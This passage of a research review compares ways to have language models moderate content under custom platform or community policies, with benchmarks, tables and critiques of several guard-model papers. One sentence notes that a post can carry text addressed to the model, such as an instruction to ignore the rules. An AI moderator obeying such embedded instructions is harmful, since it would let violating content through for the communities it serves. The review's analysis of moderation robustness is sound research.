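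These thin majorities also weaken Girón and colleagues' argument that the checklist resists annotation errors because the language model answers the questions without seeing any labels. Those errors can't affect the ten answers, but the labels still decide what each leaf predicts. A few isolated mistakes won't matter in a leaf with a clear majority, but the tree would learn a consistent bias, such as annotators excusing insults to women.

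### Fixed rules instead of local labels

A forum could avoid using any labels by writing the tree itself, since its owners presumably know whether they want to ban stereotypes. Girón and colleagues decided against fixed rules, arguing that datasets often follow unstated criteria that a written rule would miss. Paschalides and colleagues did use fixed rules, splitting each dataset's definition into two or three questions and combining the answers with a rule taken from the documentation. For HateXplain and Measuring Hate Speech, a text counted as hate speech only if it both targeted people for their identity and contained the relevant kind of abuse.

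They compared splitting the definition with asking a direct question on four datasets, using ten model setups that ranged from small classifiers to GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's current models. Both prompts contained the same definition, so this is a cleaner test of splitting than the checklist's comparison with zero-shot prompting. Splitting significantly improved macro-F1 in 20% of the comparisons and significantly lowered it in about 37%. GPT-6 Sol's score fell from 0.776 to 0.720 on HateXplain and barely changed on the other three datasets. Small models changed the most. One model's score rose from 0.220 to 0.578 on Measuring Hate Speech, and another's fell from 0.730 to 0.390 on HateCheck.

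Joining answers with "and" makes a model miss more hateful posts. If a model correctly says yes to each of two questions for 90% of hateful posts, and its errors on the two are independent, it says yes to both for only $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of them. A fitted tree can partly avoid this by ignoring a question that the model answers unreliably. Local labels in the checklist therefore both show what counts as hateful in a dataset and compensate for the model's mistakes, while fixed rules do neither. This might explain why the checklist did so much better than Paschalides and colleagues' rules, although the two experiments also used different models, prompts and measures.

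Rules can have more structure than a list of conditions joined by "and". *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for models that moderate images with text, divides platform policies into small rules and records how they interact, for example when an exception allows what another rule prohibits. Anyone who reuses parts of a policy needs to carry over these relations too, because an exception is useless without the rule it modifies.

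### Whether models can judge one part at a time

Both the checklist and the fixed rules assume that a model can answer a question about one feature of a post, such as a threat, without being influenced by another, such as a slur. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested this assumption with three criteria: openly offensive wording, harmful intent, and practical instructions for causing harm. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the same texts by one criterion at a time.

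Accuracy on each criterion can hide a model's failure to distinguish between them. For example, one post might break only a rule on wording, a second only a rule on intent, and a third both. A model that flags all three posts under both rules is right about two of the three under each rule, but gets both judgements right only for the third post. The researchers therefore also counted how often a model gave the correct pair of answers, and reported texts where the correct labels for the two criteria differed separately from texts where they matched.

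The models often gave the same answer for intent and for instructions when the criteria required different ones. They also flagged mild, joking or quoted language too often under the wording criterion, and missed much of the harmful intent. On a set of public comments from news sites, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 91% of the texts that violated the wording criterion but only 25% of those with harmful intent. These results are consistent with the view that a model's general impression of harm affects its answers regardless of the question in the prompt.

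The size of the problem is uncertain because the reference labels came from another model, GPT-4.1, which scored each text on six features. Fixed formulas then turned the scores into labels. In one check against a dataset's original labels, the derived labels agreed in 86% of cases for wording, 75% for intent and 70% for instructions. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be errors in the reference labels. Zhang and colleagues also had people label a sample of the texts and found substantial agreement with the derived labels.

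*xList-Hate* may be more exposed to this problem than its design suggests. Girón and colleagues say their prompts never mention or imply the final label, so that the model can't take a shortcut. But every request opens by telling the model it is an expert in hate speech detection, and question 3 adds that slurs are strong indicators of hate speech. A model could classify a post as hateful and then answer yes to several questions on that basis. The tree would still work on the original dataset, where that overall classification predicts the labels. It would be less useful on a forum with unusual rules, which needs ten separate answers so that it can combine them in its own way.

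## Platform policies as prompts, and models trained to follow them

A forum with unusual rules needs a model that labels content by those rules, not by a general impression of harm. Large platforms need this too, and their policies run to many pages, change often and are written for human moderators. One option is to put the policy in a general-purpose model's prompt. Another is to use a model trained on many different policies, which its developers do because they think ordinary training doesn't teach models to follow unfamiliar policies well enough.

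### From the moderators' manual to the prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the first option from the perspective of the music company Spotify. A platform puts its policy directly into a language model's input, much as the meme system U-CoT+ does with its guidelines, instead of training a classifier on labelled posts.

In their experiments, the prompt first tells the model that it is a helpful content moderation assistant. It then lists each category, such as self-harm or hate, with the policy's description of it. The software lets the model answer only with one of the listed categories.

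Replacing labeled examples with a written policy in a prompt removes some safeguards. When a model learns a policy from thousands of labels, one annotator's misreading has little effect because the other labels outweigh it. A prompt states each rule once, so an ambiguous sentence can affect how the model classifies every post. The model also applies its interpretation without asking for clarification, whereas annotators used to test drafts by inventing awkward cases and asking the policy writers what they meant. Annotators also shared enough background with the writers to understand what the text left implicit.

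A platform still needs some posts labelled by people to check whether a prompt conveys its writers' intent. Palla and colleagues say this check usually means comparing the model's decisions with people's.

### The same policy in different formats

Palla and colleagues tested how much a policy's presentation matters, using 2,115 requests that users had typed to create playlists. Moderators from a large music platform had labelled each request as harmless or as a violation of one category. The team rewrote the policy in five styles, keeping the meaning nearly constant, and ran each version five times with GPT-4o-mini.

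The version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and the wordy version was the least. A version with altered punctuation and a concise one had nearly the same overall accuracy, 78.90% and 78.97%, but their accuracies differed within individual categories. The researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and it resembles what Dragomir found when changing definitions. A user's request could be blocked under one version and accepted under the other. Switching from plain text to a data format such as JSON or XML also changed the results.

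These changes still affected larger models, though less than smaller ones. In one comparison with a highly capable model, the bulleted and everyday-language versions had nearly the same average accuracy, but the everyday-language version scored about five points higher on hate.

Average accuracy rose as the team added detail to the policies, although some categories benefited more than others. The team started each policy as a one-sentence description and expanded it in stages. For hate, later stages added items such as dehumanising statements, slurs and praise for hate groups. The wordy version, by contrast, had probably done badly because it used more words to state the same rules. These results come mainly from one older model and one platform's playlist requests, so the ranking of styles may not hold elsewhere.

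Palla and colleagues also worry that if models handle simple, structured rules best, platforms may start to write only such rules and drop those that depend on context. They compare this to the standard broadcasting code of the 1950s and 1960s, which made local American television stations more alike. The concern is plausible, but their experiments measure models' accuracy, not how policy authors respond to it.

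### The case against relying on a prompt

Neumann, Turk and colleagues argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (July 2026) that a written prompt can't give a community reliable control over moderation. The paper reports no experiments.

A model developer's instructions are supposed to override those of a company that builds on the model, which in turn override a user's. A forum's rules therefore apply only where they don't conflict with the developer's instructions. Suppose the Norland forum lets its members make harsh jokes about themselves, but the developer has told the model to treat such jokes as hateful. The forum's owners may think their rule is binding, but the model is supposed to follow the developer's instruction instead.

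They also doubt that prompted models are stable enough. A post can contain text addressed to the model, such as an instruction to ignore the rules, and the software around a model can change its behaviour too.

Neumann and colleagues' other main argument would apply even to a perfectly accurate model. On many forums, volunteers write the rules, discuss hard cases, hear appeals and revise the rules as the community changes. If a model takes over the daily decisions, the volunteers lose the practice that taught them where the rules fail. They may keep the prompt secret to prevent people from exploiting it, so members can't see the rules that apply to them. They may also reword rules to suit the model. The researchers conclude that models should only assist people, partly because a model can't take responsibility for a decision.

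The priority argument is probably weaker for labelling than for other tasks. Judging whether a post breaks a rule doesn't require a model to write anything harmful, so the task often doesn't conflict with the developer's instructions. In Casanova and colleagues' experiment, broad definitions made models flag more and narrow ones made them flag less. A community that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, can also write the top-level instructions itself. The model still keeps the concept of harm it acquired in training, and this matters most under a permissive policy, when the model has to pass content it would normally flag.

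Palla and colleagues' own recommendations are the best reply. They suggest testing each policy in several wordings, collecting difficult cases such as satire and regional references, and logging every change to a prompt and the reason for it. They also describe current systems as hybrids in which people oversee the model. Neumann and colleagues ask for similar tests and for human decisions, and neither group defends using a prompt that nobody checks, so the two groups disagree less than the later paper's title suggests.

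That reply deals with stability better than with self-government. A volunteer who sees only the cases that are difficult for a model may or may not keep a good sense of the community, and more accurate labels wouldn't settle the matter. Developers can try to train models to apply unfamiliar policies more accurately.

### One post, several correct labels

Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to use a policy. If every example comes with the same policy, a model can get every training label right by learning which posts are harmful, without using the policy text. Developers therefore train the model on the same item under different policies, so that it needs the policy to get the labels right. The table shows this for the Norland post, "People who move here from Norland are always late. Typical."

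| Policy in the prompt | Correct label |
|---|---|
| No negative stereotypes about immigrants | Violation |
| No threats or calls for violence | Allowed |
| No negative stereotypes about immigrants, except mild remarks about punctuality | Allowed |

A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer all three times, so it must be wrong at least once. When two policies require opposite labels for the same post, it gets exactly one right, however well it understands the post.

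*SingGuard* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, explains how to produce such examples in bulk. The team takes an item and a rule, then edits the rule by widening it, narrowing it, adding an exemption or changing how much evidence of intent it requires. They then relabel the item using the edited text. The label changes only in some cases, so the model can't learn that an edited rule always reverses the answer. The team shows the full policy in some prompts and a single rule in others, and varies the titles and numbering, so that the model can't rely on a rule's usual position or name.

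Language models propose and check many of these rules and labels. This makes a large training set affordable, but any misreading the models share can end up in the data.

### Five policies for the same images

Two image benchmarks test whether a model's decisions change with the policy. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, March 2026) introduced one of them, SafeEditBench, which contains about sixty pairs of images. One image in each pair shows something harmful. An image-editing model made the other by altering only the harmful part, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera.

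Google's Gemini model wrote five policies, and people labelled every image under each one. The most permissive, L1, allows all the images. The strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images violate it. L3 and L4 are closer to mainstream standards.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. They used either ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. The L1 column shows accuracy because L1 contains no violations. The other columns show F1 for violations.

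| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| Fine-tuning on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
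| Reinforcement learning on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

The model fine-tuned on L1 called every image safe under every policy, presumably because all or nearly all of its training labels were "safe". Llama Guard, a moderation model from Meta tested without further training, did nearly the same. It scored 100 on L1, 42.4 on L4 and 0 on the other three.

Piao and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't generalise across policies, but the other rows show smaller losses. Fine-tuning on L5 lowered the score on L1 by 6.8 points and on L2 by 1.4, but raised the plain average over all five policies by 2.3. They also credit reinforcement learning with reducing overfitting. It did avoid the collapse, but it may look stable partly because it changed the model so little. On L5, for example, it added only 2.5 points, while fine-tuning added 14.

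The best of the trained models, which learned from edited pairs of images through reinforcement learning, scored 49.4 overall, barely above the untrained model's 48.7. On UnsafeBench, where a single policy applies to every image, another version of the method raised the score from 41.7 to 72.2. The training was therefore much better at teaching the model to recognise harm than to follow a new policy.

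On L1, the policy allowed every image in the test set, but the untrained model passed only 47.5% of them. This is useful evidence in the dispute about prompts. It is what Neumann and colleagues' argument would predict for a permissive community, although a small model may just be bad at reading long policies.

### Twenty-eight policies and a score for pairs

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the larger benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, which has 2,000 test instances made from 265 images. Its 28 policies combine seven kinds of risk with settings such as medical education, journalism and family-safe sites. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and an image is a violation if any of them forbids it. Nearly every image is a violation in some prompts and allowed in others.

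Three models answer narrow factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and the majority answer is used. A short program for each policy then computes the label from these answers, so the labels can't reflect an annotator's unwritten standard, as they can in a hate speech dataset. When people judged a sample without seeing the labels, they agreed with 88% to 90% of them.

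Ordinary F1 can hide a failure to read the policy, so the benchmark adds a Policy Shift Score. It groups instances that share an image and a kind of risk, then takes every pair in the group whose correct labels differ. A pair counts only if the model gets both labels right. If $F_g$ is the set of such pairs in group $g$, and there are $G$ groups, then

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\frac{\text{pairs in } F_g \text{ with both labels right}}{|F_g|}$$

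A model that ignores the policy gets a paired score of 0, and one that tosses a coin for each answer gets about 25%. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a moderation model, had an average F1 of 59.2 but a paired score of 3.2. It apparently flagged many risky images regardless of the policy.

The researchers' own model, PolicyShiftGuard, starts from Qwen2.5-VL and goes through two stages of training. The first teaches it to read sets of policies in varying order and give a short answer. The second uses pairs in which the image stays the same while one set of policies forbids it and the other allows it. Let $s^+$ be the model's score for "violation" under the policies that forbid the image, and $s^-$ its score under those that allow it. An extra penalty applies unless the first exceeds the second by a margin $m$:

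$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

With a margin of 1, scores of 0.4 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.7. A model that ignores the policy has equal scores and always gets a penalty of 1, so it can reduce the penalty only by using the policy text.

The next table covers the half of the benchmark whose 12 policies don't appear in the training data. All figures are percentages.

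| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no policy training | 50.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 61.1 | 47.8 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 69.9 | 67.0 | 70.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.5 | 27.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 78.3 | 74.2 | 55.9 |
| People | 90.0 | 91.1 | – |

Training greatly improved the 7-billion-parameter model. But Gemini, without special training for this task, had higher accuracy and F1 on the unseen policies. It trailed only on the paired score, where the trained model was better at changing its answer when a policy reversed the label. The trained model was also much faster, taking about 0.16 seconds per decision compared with about 6 for Gemini. Policy training is therefore an effective way to improve a small, fast model, but these results don't show that a strong general model needs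 it.

The 12 policies are also "unseen" only in a limited sense, since they cover the same seven kinds of risk as the training policies and have the same structured style. Even so, the trained model's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the familiar policies to 69.9% on the new ones. Song and colleagues' test on SafeEditBench is more convincing because another team produced its policies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 there, 13 points above the untrained model, whereas Piao and colleagues' own training had gained less than one point.

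Comparisons between versions of the model suggest that the pairs were responsible for much of the improvement. The first stage alone gave the larger model an average F1 of 72.9 across both halves of the benchmark. The second stage raised it to 76.9, but without the pair penalty the same stage lowered it to 59.2, so more examples were not enough by themselves. The second stage also raised the paired score on new policies from 57.5 to 70.4, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83.1 to 73.8.

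Training the model to reason before answering lowered its average F1 to 64.6. *SingGuard*, by contrast, uses step-by-step reasoning for new or changed rules. It reports that a model that begins with "safe" or "unsafe" may use its reasoning to justify that first word, so its reinforcement learning excludes the first word from the update and rewards the final answer. With this method, accuracy on 2,000 examples with changing rules was 74.2%, compared with 64.7% for an untrained model. Reasoning may help only when training stops the model from using it to defend a hasty first answer, but the two projects differ in too many ways to be sure.

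### Text policies that the model has not seen

The closest text equivalent is *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025). Its models check whether a chatbot has obeyed its owner's policy, so they classify conversations rather than social media posts. Typical rules forbid giving discounts or discussing religion.

The team wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with the help of language models, and combined and reworded them into 40,000 policies. Other models wrote conversations for each policy. GPT-4o then labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules better than long lists. The trained model has the harder task of deciding whether a conversation breaks any rule in the policy. The 543 test conversations come with policies of up to 91 rules, and none of those rules appears in the training data.

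On this test, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard reached an F1 of 73.1, compared with 60.7 for the model it started from and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3 scored 13.1, even with an added category for policy violations. To find what caused the improvement, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on different mixtures of data. The table gives F1 on WildGuard, a test of conventional safety categories, and on their own test of custom policies.

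| Training data | WildGuard | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Conventional safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

Training on conventional safety data taught the model to detect familiar harms but did little to help it apply custom policies. Training on varied policies greatly improved its handling of unseen rules and also helped it detect conventional harms, even though those policies contained no standard list of safety categories. This is good evidence that training on varied policies teaches a model something more general than a list of banned topics.

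For each policy, the test's writers produced some conversations that broke the rules and others that kept them. Because the conversation changes along with the label, a model might get some of these right without applying the policy, by noticing that a chatbot behaved oddly. *LPG* (2026) describes a stricter check that works like the image pairs. For 30% of the unsafe examples, it deletes every rule that the example breaks, shuffles the remaining rules and changes the correct label to safe. A model that still answers "unsafe" is reacting to the content rather than the policy.

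### A separate model for each policy

Another response is to train a separate model for each policy. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026), a method developed at the company Plurai, trains a small model this way, using only a description of the policy and a few unlabelled examples.

A language model, the generator, first lists the ways cases can vary, then writes examples close to the boundary between allowed and forbidden. Another model, the advocate, argues for the intended label, and a panel of other models judges the case. If the panel can't agree, the generator revises the example using their objections, and discards it if repeated attempts fail. The remaining examples become the training data.

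One policy requires a chatbot to redirect users who repeat or rephrase the same message three times. The generator wrote a conversation in which a user asks whether adding bets to a combined wager raises the payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing bets lowers it. These were meant to be different questions, but one judge flagged them as possible rephrasings of a single question, so the generator replaced one with a question about cashing out early. This made the label more reliable but removed a case that the policy's wording doesn't settle. A model trained on such data may learn little about the cases people would most want to discuss.

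Mazza and Levi tested the method on two rules from DynaGuard's benchmark, about repetition and privacy, and on checks of AI-written plans and health advice. The comparison includes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025 for moderation under a user-supplied policy. The model reasons about the policy and returns a label with an explanation. *CourtGuard* (2026) includes a prompt for the 20-billion-parameter version that lists violating content, labelled 1, and allowed content, labelled 0, for each category. For example, medical advice without a disclaimer is a violation, but general educational information is allowed.

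The table shows percentage accuracy on the human-curated test items, which number between 112 and 200 per task.

| Model | Repetition | Privacy | Plans | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, prompted | 48 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen 14B, trained with BARRED | 93 | 85 | 92 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, trained with BARRED | 96 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 89 | 77 | 87 | 75 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 90 | 82 | 80 | 85 |
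| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 94 | 87 | 92 | 73 |

The prompted Qwen model scored close to chance on three of the tasks, and synthetic training brought it roughly level with much stronger models. The trained model's differences from GPT-5-mini on the first three tasks are too small to mean much with so few items. Without any training on these policies, gpt-oss-safeguard did far better than the prompted Qwen model. It still averaged slightly less than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, neither of which is a dedicated moderation model. Four narrow tasks can't show how it would handle hate speech or a forum's rules.

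BARRED's procedure for making training data transfers across policies, but each resulting model is trained on only one. A platform that changes a rule therefore has to generate new examples and train again. That may be acceptable for a stable rule that applies to millions of messages, but it gives up the main advantage of policy-as-prompt, which is that a platform can change a rule without retraining.

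### Rules from real communities

Reddit is a natural place to test this because each of its communities, called subreddits, has its own rules and volunteer moderators. According to *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), prompted models reach only moderate accuracy on Reddit. They struggle with community-specific rules and do better with near-universal ones, such as bans on incivility and hate speech. This fits the view that a model's existing concept of harm limits its accuracy. Community-specific rules are also where subreddits most need a model that applies the rule as written.

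Some of these failures may come from missing context or uncertain labels rather than from the model. *The Gray Area* (2026), which studies disagreement between Reddit's moderators, gives six models a subreddit's name, description and rules along with one comment. The models must predict whether moderators approved or removed the comment and, if they removed it, name the broken rule. The input leaves out the earlier discussion, which a moderator could read. Where moderators disagree, the recorded decision is also as uncertain a standard as the majority label on the Norland post. Systems that store past decisions as precedents are meant to capture some of the moderators' unwritten practice.

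A benchmark built from real policies also may not test whether models follow them. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policy documents, including Reddit's and Discord's. For each rule, language models wrote an item that broke it and a similar item that complied. On the items from online communities, 19 moderation systems had F1 scores between 1.3 and 75.7, which shows that many of them miss things that real platforms prohibit. But each pair keeps the rule fixed and changes the item, the reverse of PolicyShiftBench's design, so a system that applies a broad enough definition of harm could do well without using any policy.

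The reported tests of DynaGuard, PolicyShiftGuard and BARRED use synthetic conversations, labels computed from rules or specially prepared tasks, so they don't show whether policy training would help with a subreddit's own rules. A direct test would use real posts from two subreddits with conflicting rules, all labeled by both groups of moderators. Each model would judge every post twice, once under each set of rules. The posts on which the moderators disagree would show whether the model had followed the rules it was given.

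## Written rules compared with labelled examples

Volunteer moderators of a subreddit with one free afternoon to set up a model could write down what they object to or label a few dozen old posts. Either the rules or the labelled posts can go straight into a prompt, so it matters which helps the model classify posts more accurately.

### What a rule and an example each leave open

A rule states a boundary, but its words are open to interpretation. "No negative stereotypes about immigrants" covers future posts, but it doesn't settle whether the mild Norland post about lateness is bad enough to break the rule. A labelled example settles one case, and the model has to guess the rest of the boundary.

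Suppose the prompt shows the Norland post, labelled a violation, and a compliment about a Norland bakery, labelled allowed. A ban on stereotypes fits both labels, but so does a ban on criticising Norlanders or on complaining about lateness. Adding "The Norland team turned up late on Saturday", labelled allowed, rules out both alternatives, while adding a second compliment would rule out neither. The choice of examples can therefore matter more than their number.

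He and colleagues' test with placeholders suggested that how well examples work also depends on the category's name. In tests of harmful content, the examples only need to adjust the model's existing idea of "harmful".

### Guidelines against four to ten memes

The most direct comparison uses U-CoT+, the system that turns memes into text and judges them by a written guideline. In *Read as You See*, another version of the paper on that system, Pan, Quan and colleagues (2025) compared its guidelines with 4, 6, 8 and 10 labelled examples. For each dataset, they picked 10 to 20 representative training memes and had GPT-4o describe them. They then drew examples at random from this pool, balancing harmful and harmless memes.

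The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, compared with the same model given neither a guideline nor examples. The guideline figures are averages over the reworded, shuffled and modified versions, and the example figures are averages over the four prompt sizes.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-14B, guideline | Qwen2.5-14B, examples | Mistral-12B, guideline | Mistral-12B, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
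| FHM | +1.8 | −0.7 | +4.2 | −0.7 |
| HarMeme | +22.1 | +4.8 | +14.8 | +1.2 |
| Harm-P | +4.2 | +1.2 | +4.5 | +1.8 |
| MultiOFF | +0.5 | −0.7 | +2.7 | −0.7 |
| MAMI | +2.0 | +1.3 | +2.2 | +1.2 |
| PrideMM | +3.7 | +0.4 | +6.5 | +0.8 |

These results are for each model's main source of meme descriptions. Across all sources, guidelines did better than examples in 24 of the paper's 26 comparisons. One exception was Qwen2.5-14B on MAMI with descriptions from Qwen2-VL, where examples added 2.7 points and guidelines added 2.0, a difference of about seven memes in a thousand. The other was Mistral on MultiOFF, where both lowered accuracy, but examples lowered it less.

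The gap was largest on HarMeme, plausibly because of how its memes were labelled. Pan and colleagues found that the labels lean heavily towards calling a meme harmful if it could damage Donald Trump's public image. A guideline can describe this tendency in one sentence, whereas four random memes might not reveal it and even ten might suggest several other patterns. Misogynistic memes tend to be more explicit, which may be why a few examples were nearly as useful as rules on MAMI.

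The examples worked worse for Mistral than its accuracy suggests. On HarMeme they raised its accuracy by 1.2 points but lowered its macro-F1 by 4.8, and on MultiOFF its macro-F1 fell by 5.7. The examples seem to have pushed the model towards one answer.

Pan and colleagues conclude that these models have a limited ability to learn from examples in this task. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the examples were not chosen to resemble the meme being judged. GPT-4o also described the examples, while small image models described the test memes, so the descriptions may have differed in style. The guideline writers could use the dataset's documentation as well as its memes.

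### Examples chosen to match each post

In *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms*, Bonagiri, Li and colleagues (2025) chose examples separately for each item. The models classified YouTube videos, the main dataset, as harmful or harmless from their titles alone. For each new title, software searched a pool of labelled titles for 8 to 14 that together covered as much of the new title's content as possible. A title about winning money on slot machines might bring up one example about gambling and another about get-rich-quick schemes.

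The best search method matched each word or part of a word in the new title with the closest one in a candidate example. Compared with using no examples, this method raised accuracy from about 69% to 78.6% for GPT-4o-mini, from 70.0% to 78.3% for GPT-3.5, and from 65.2% to 71.2% for Mistral 7B. Llama 2 13B gained only about two points in the paper's main results, although a later table lists a much higher score for it. The number of examples hardly mattered; GPT-4o-mini scored 78.2% with eight and 78.1% with fourteen.

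Bonagiri and colleagues also added written definitions of six kinds of harm to prompts that already contained examples. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by only 0.37 points with eight examples and 0.17 with fourteen, so they recommend shorter prompts. But they didn't test the definitions without examples, where the definitions might have helped a good deal. The definitions count "how to" and "top 10" titles as harmful clickbait. Few models would infer that from the word "harmful", but the examples had probably already shown it.

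The reference labels may also have favoured the GPT models in the test, because crowdworkers, domain experts and a GPT model decided each label by majority vote.

Results on two other datasets are harder to interpret. On Measuring Hate Speech, eight examples raised GPT-4o-mini from 77.1% to 94.4% but barely changed GPT-3.5, which started at 91.6%. Two much simpler few-shot classifiers reached 87% and 89%, so the distinction seems easy to learn, and GPT-4o-mini had probably misplaced the boundary between categories before it saw examples. On toxic comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, examples lowered GPT-4o-mini from 75.4% to 72.7% in one table but raised it from 71.5% to 88.5% in another. Without an explanation for the conflict, the Jigsaw results shouldn't count as evidence for either written rules or labelled examples.

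The few-shot prompt here still requires a lot of labelling. Its eight examples change with every title, so someone has to label a pool large enough to contain good matches. Pan and colleagues drew their examples from at most 20 labelled memes per dataset, which is much closer to the number a forum could label in an afternoon.

### Borrowing examples from another dataset

A forum without labelled posts could borrow some from another dataset, but the labels would follow someone else's definition. Kocielnik, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2022), in *Can You Label Less by Using Out-of-Domain Data?*, tried to solve this by pairing each borrowed post with the question its annotators had answered. A post might come with "Does this post contain sexual content?" and the answer "Yes". The prompt ended with a new post and a new question, such as "Does this post contain sexually explicit language?"

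The new posts were tweets about the #MeToo movement. The borrowed posts came from two older datasets, SBIC and HASOC, which together supplied six kinds of label. For each tweet, the software picked 32 examples with similar wording from the borrowed posts and from 100 to 2,000 labelled tweets. The models were early language models with 1.3 to 22 billion parameters.

With 100 labelled tweets and no posts borrowed from other datasets, the largest model had a ROC AUC of 0.577 for sexually explicit content. Every kind of borrowed label raised it, to between 0.613 and 0.703. For toxicity, the model started at 0.610, and every kind of borrowed label lowered it, to between 0.565 and 0.592. With 2,000 labelled tweets, the HASOC labels improved toxicity classification, but the SBIC labels still made it worse.

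Labels with more similar definitions didn't transfer better. SBIC's label for lewd content is the closest in meaning to "sexually explicit", yet it raised the score only to 0.619, while HASOC's broad label for hateful, offensive or profane posts raised it to 0.703. Kocielnik and colleagues found that borrowing helped less where a model already did well, with a correlation of −0.66 between starting score and gain. Part of that correlation may arise because the gain is measured from the starting score, so a starting score that is low by chance makes the gain look larger.

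Every prompt with borrowed examples included the examples' original questions, so the experiment can't show whether those questions helped the models translate between definitions. The reference labels for the tweets also came from software, Perspective API. These results are only early evidence that borrowed examples can hurt performance.

Later evidence is mixed. Shubeli and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Antypas and Camacho-Collados that pooling labelled posts from several hate speech datasets improves performance on average, though it may still have fallen on some datasets. *The Benefits of Label-Description Training for Zero-Shot Text Classification* (2023) compared models fine-tuned on descriptions of labels with models fine-tuned on examples from another dataset. The models trained on descriptions did better in three of four cases when the others had ten examples per label, and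 in two of four when they had 100. But the tasks included sorting news by topic, and people agree much more about what counts as science news than about what counts as toxic.

### Combining rules and examples

A prompt can contain both written rules and labelled examples, but using both seems to help little more than using one. In Casanova and colleagues' experiment, a definition with four examples did no better than the definition alone. Similarly, the YouTube models gained little from definitions once they had examples.

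A guideline can also include examples. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tested eight open models with the IHRA definition of antisemitism, which comes with a list of contemporary examples. This longer text didn't reliably improve results over a short definition, and some models did worse with it. The examples describe kinds of antisemitic statement and are not labelled posts, so a model may have to interpret them as much as the rule itself.

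Labelled posts can also help to write a better rule. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) keeps an official policy fixed and uses labelled posts to produce a "playbook" that explains how to apply it. For HateXplain, the playbook adds more detailed clauses, including some on people referring to their own group and on posts that condemn bigotry. Macro-F1 was 68.4% with a playbook that Google's Gemini 4 Argon produced from 680 labelled posts, split 480 to 200. That score alone doesn't show how much the playbook improved on the policy alone. A practical advantage over examples is that moderators can read the playbook and correct a clause they disagree with.

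### Letting past decisions vote

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) goes furthest in relying on labelled examples instead of written rules. Its system, CaseLaw, finds past posts that resemble the new one and makes its final decision by a vote of their labels. It doesn't give a model the policy or ask it for a verdict at that step. The team works at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese company behind the social platform RedNote.

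A model called NoteCap first reduces each post to its most suspicious passages, quoted word for word, along with its main claim, topic and style of expression. The quotations matter because a summary can lose the words that make a post harmful. An encoder then turns this record into a vector, and the system retrieves the 16 closest cases from its library. A case votes only if it is similar enough to the new post, and each case has its own threshold. If $s_i$ is the similarity of case $i$, $\tau_i$ its threshold and $y_i$ its current label, the decision is

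$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{\ell}\; \big|\{\, i : s_i \ge \tau_i,\; y_i = \ell \,\}\big|$$

If two labels tie, the one whose cases are more similar on average wins. If no case qualifies, a person decides. The next table shows an invented vote on the Norland post, with four cases instead of 16.

| Past post | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norlanders can't keep an appointment" | 0.91 | 0.80 | Violation | Yes |
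| "Late again, how very Norland" | 0.88 | 0.80 | Violation | Yes |
| "Norland's trains never run on time" | 0.84 | 0.75 | Allowed | Yes |
| "Norlanders are ruining this town" | 0.78 | 0.85 | Violation | No |

The Norland post is a violation by two votes to one. If the moderators later decide to allow mild remarks about punctuality, they can relabel the first two cases without retraining a model or rewriting a prompt. The same post is then allowed by three votes to none.

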